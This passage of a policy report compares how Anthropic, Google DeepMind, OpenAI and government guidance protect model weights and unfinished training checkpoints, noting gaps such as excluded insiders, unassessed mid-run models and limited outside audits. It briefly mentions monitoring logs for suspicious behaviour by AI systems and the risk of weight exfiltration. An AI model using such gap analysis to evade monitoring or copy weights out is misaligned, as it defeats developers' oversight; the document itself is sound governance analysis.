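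Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter in form. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. That is a reasonable concern about the industry, but the newer policy gives outsiders less to rely on when judging how well Anthropic protects a particular checkpoint.

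RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its similarly named ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. This difference matters on a training cluster because researchers with legitimate access are a large part of the risk. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections that month, it said they included two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth, but it didn't publish the size of those limits.

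Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company had begun two ambitious security research projects by April 2026. The company removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to judge the protection.

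Google DeepMind ties its goals to RAND's levels more directly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that cross its thresholds for help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. Like Anthropic, it argued that society gets the full benefit of strong security only if other developers adopt it too.

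The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used its own categories instead of RAND's. A model with "High" capability needed security controls that met a corresponding standard, such as least privilege, continuous monitoring and regular checks by outside auditors. A model with "Critical" capability needed safeguards even during development, which matters for training clusters because such a model can be dangerous long before its release. OpenAI tightened its research clusters again after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, so the 2025 document alone is a poor guide to its current practice.

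### Official guidance

Government guidance covers some of the same measures in less detail. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They advised organisations to restrict the interfaces to model weights and to store the weights in a separate, tightly controlled zone or a hardware security module, a device that protects secrets and performs operations with them. The advice is mainly for organisations that run AI systems, so it barely covers saving and restarting training runs.

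The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more useful for checkpoints. Developers who follow its security chapter keep a register of all devices and locations that store the parameters of unreleased models. They also prevent parameters from being copied to unmanaged devices and decrypt them only into temporary memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

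California requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer, but it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a framework under which unauthorised exfiltration would count as a critical incident even if no one was harmed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also identifies both training infrastructure and weights as valuable targets for attackers.

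### Do the rules cover an unfinished run?

These documents mostly refer to "weights" or "parameters", and a training save contains more than that.

| Document | What it sets out to protect | Parts of a training save that clearly fit |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Learned parameters | 16-bit weights and master weights |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Techniques, methods and know-how | Settings that reveal the recipe |
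| Anthropic's policy | Model weights | 16-bit weights and master weights |
| EU code | Parameters of unreleased models | Weights from unfinished runs |

Intermediate checkpoints contain weights, so a careful security team would include them under any of these documents, and RAND's report explicitly mentions leftover training checkpoints. Adam's running averages fit none of the descriptions well because they are neither learned parameters nor a training method. A company that reads the documents narrowly could also overlook the weights stored in its optimizer files, so each policy should explicitly cover every file from which someone could reconstruct weights.

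Another gap arises because developers tie their strongest protections to a model's capabilities, but may not have tested a model that is still in training. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its publicly deployed models and some that it uses internally, so the report may not cover a checkpoint from halfway through a training run. RAND suggests that a developer could apply strict security by default to any potentially risky model that nobody has assessed yet. For a long run, the developer would then choose the security level before saving the first checkpoint.

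Outside checks on these security measures remain limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the results were good. The policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can request one at other times. Anthropic itself wrote the section on notable security controls in its first Risk Report under the new policy.

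Auditors also certify developers' commercial services against general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. A company can hold such a certificate without meeting RAND's SL3 or deleting its old checkpoints. None of the three developers appears to have published an independent test of whether an insider could copy an intermediate checkpoint out of its training cluster.
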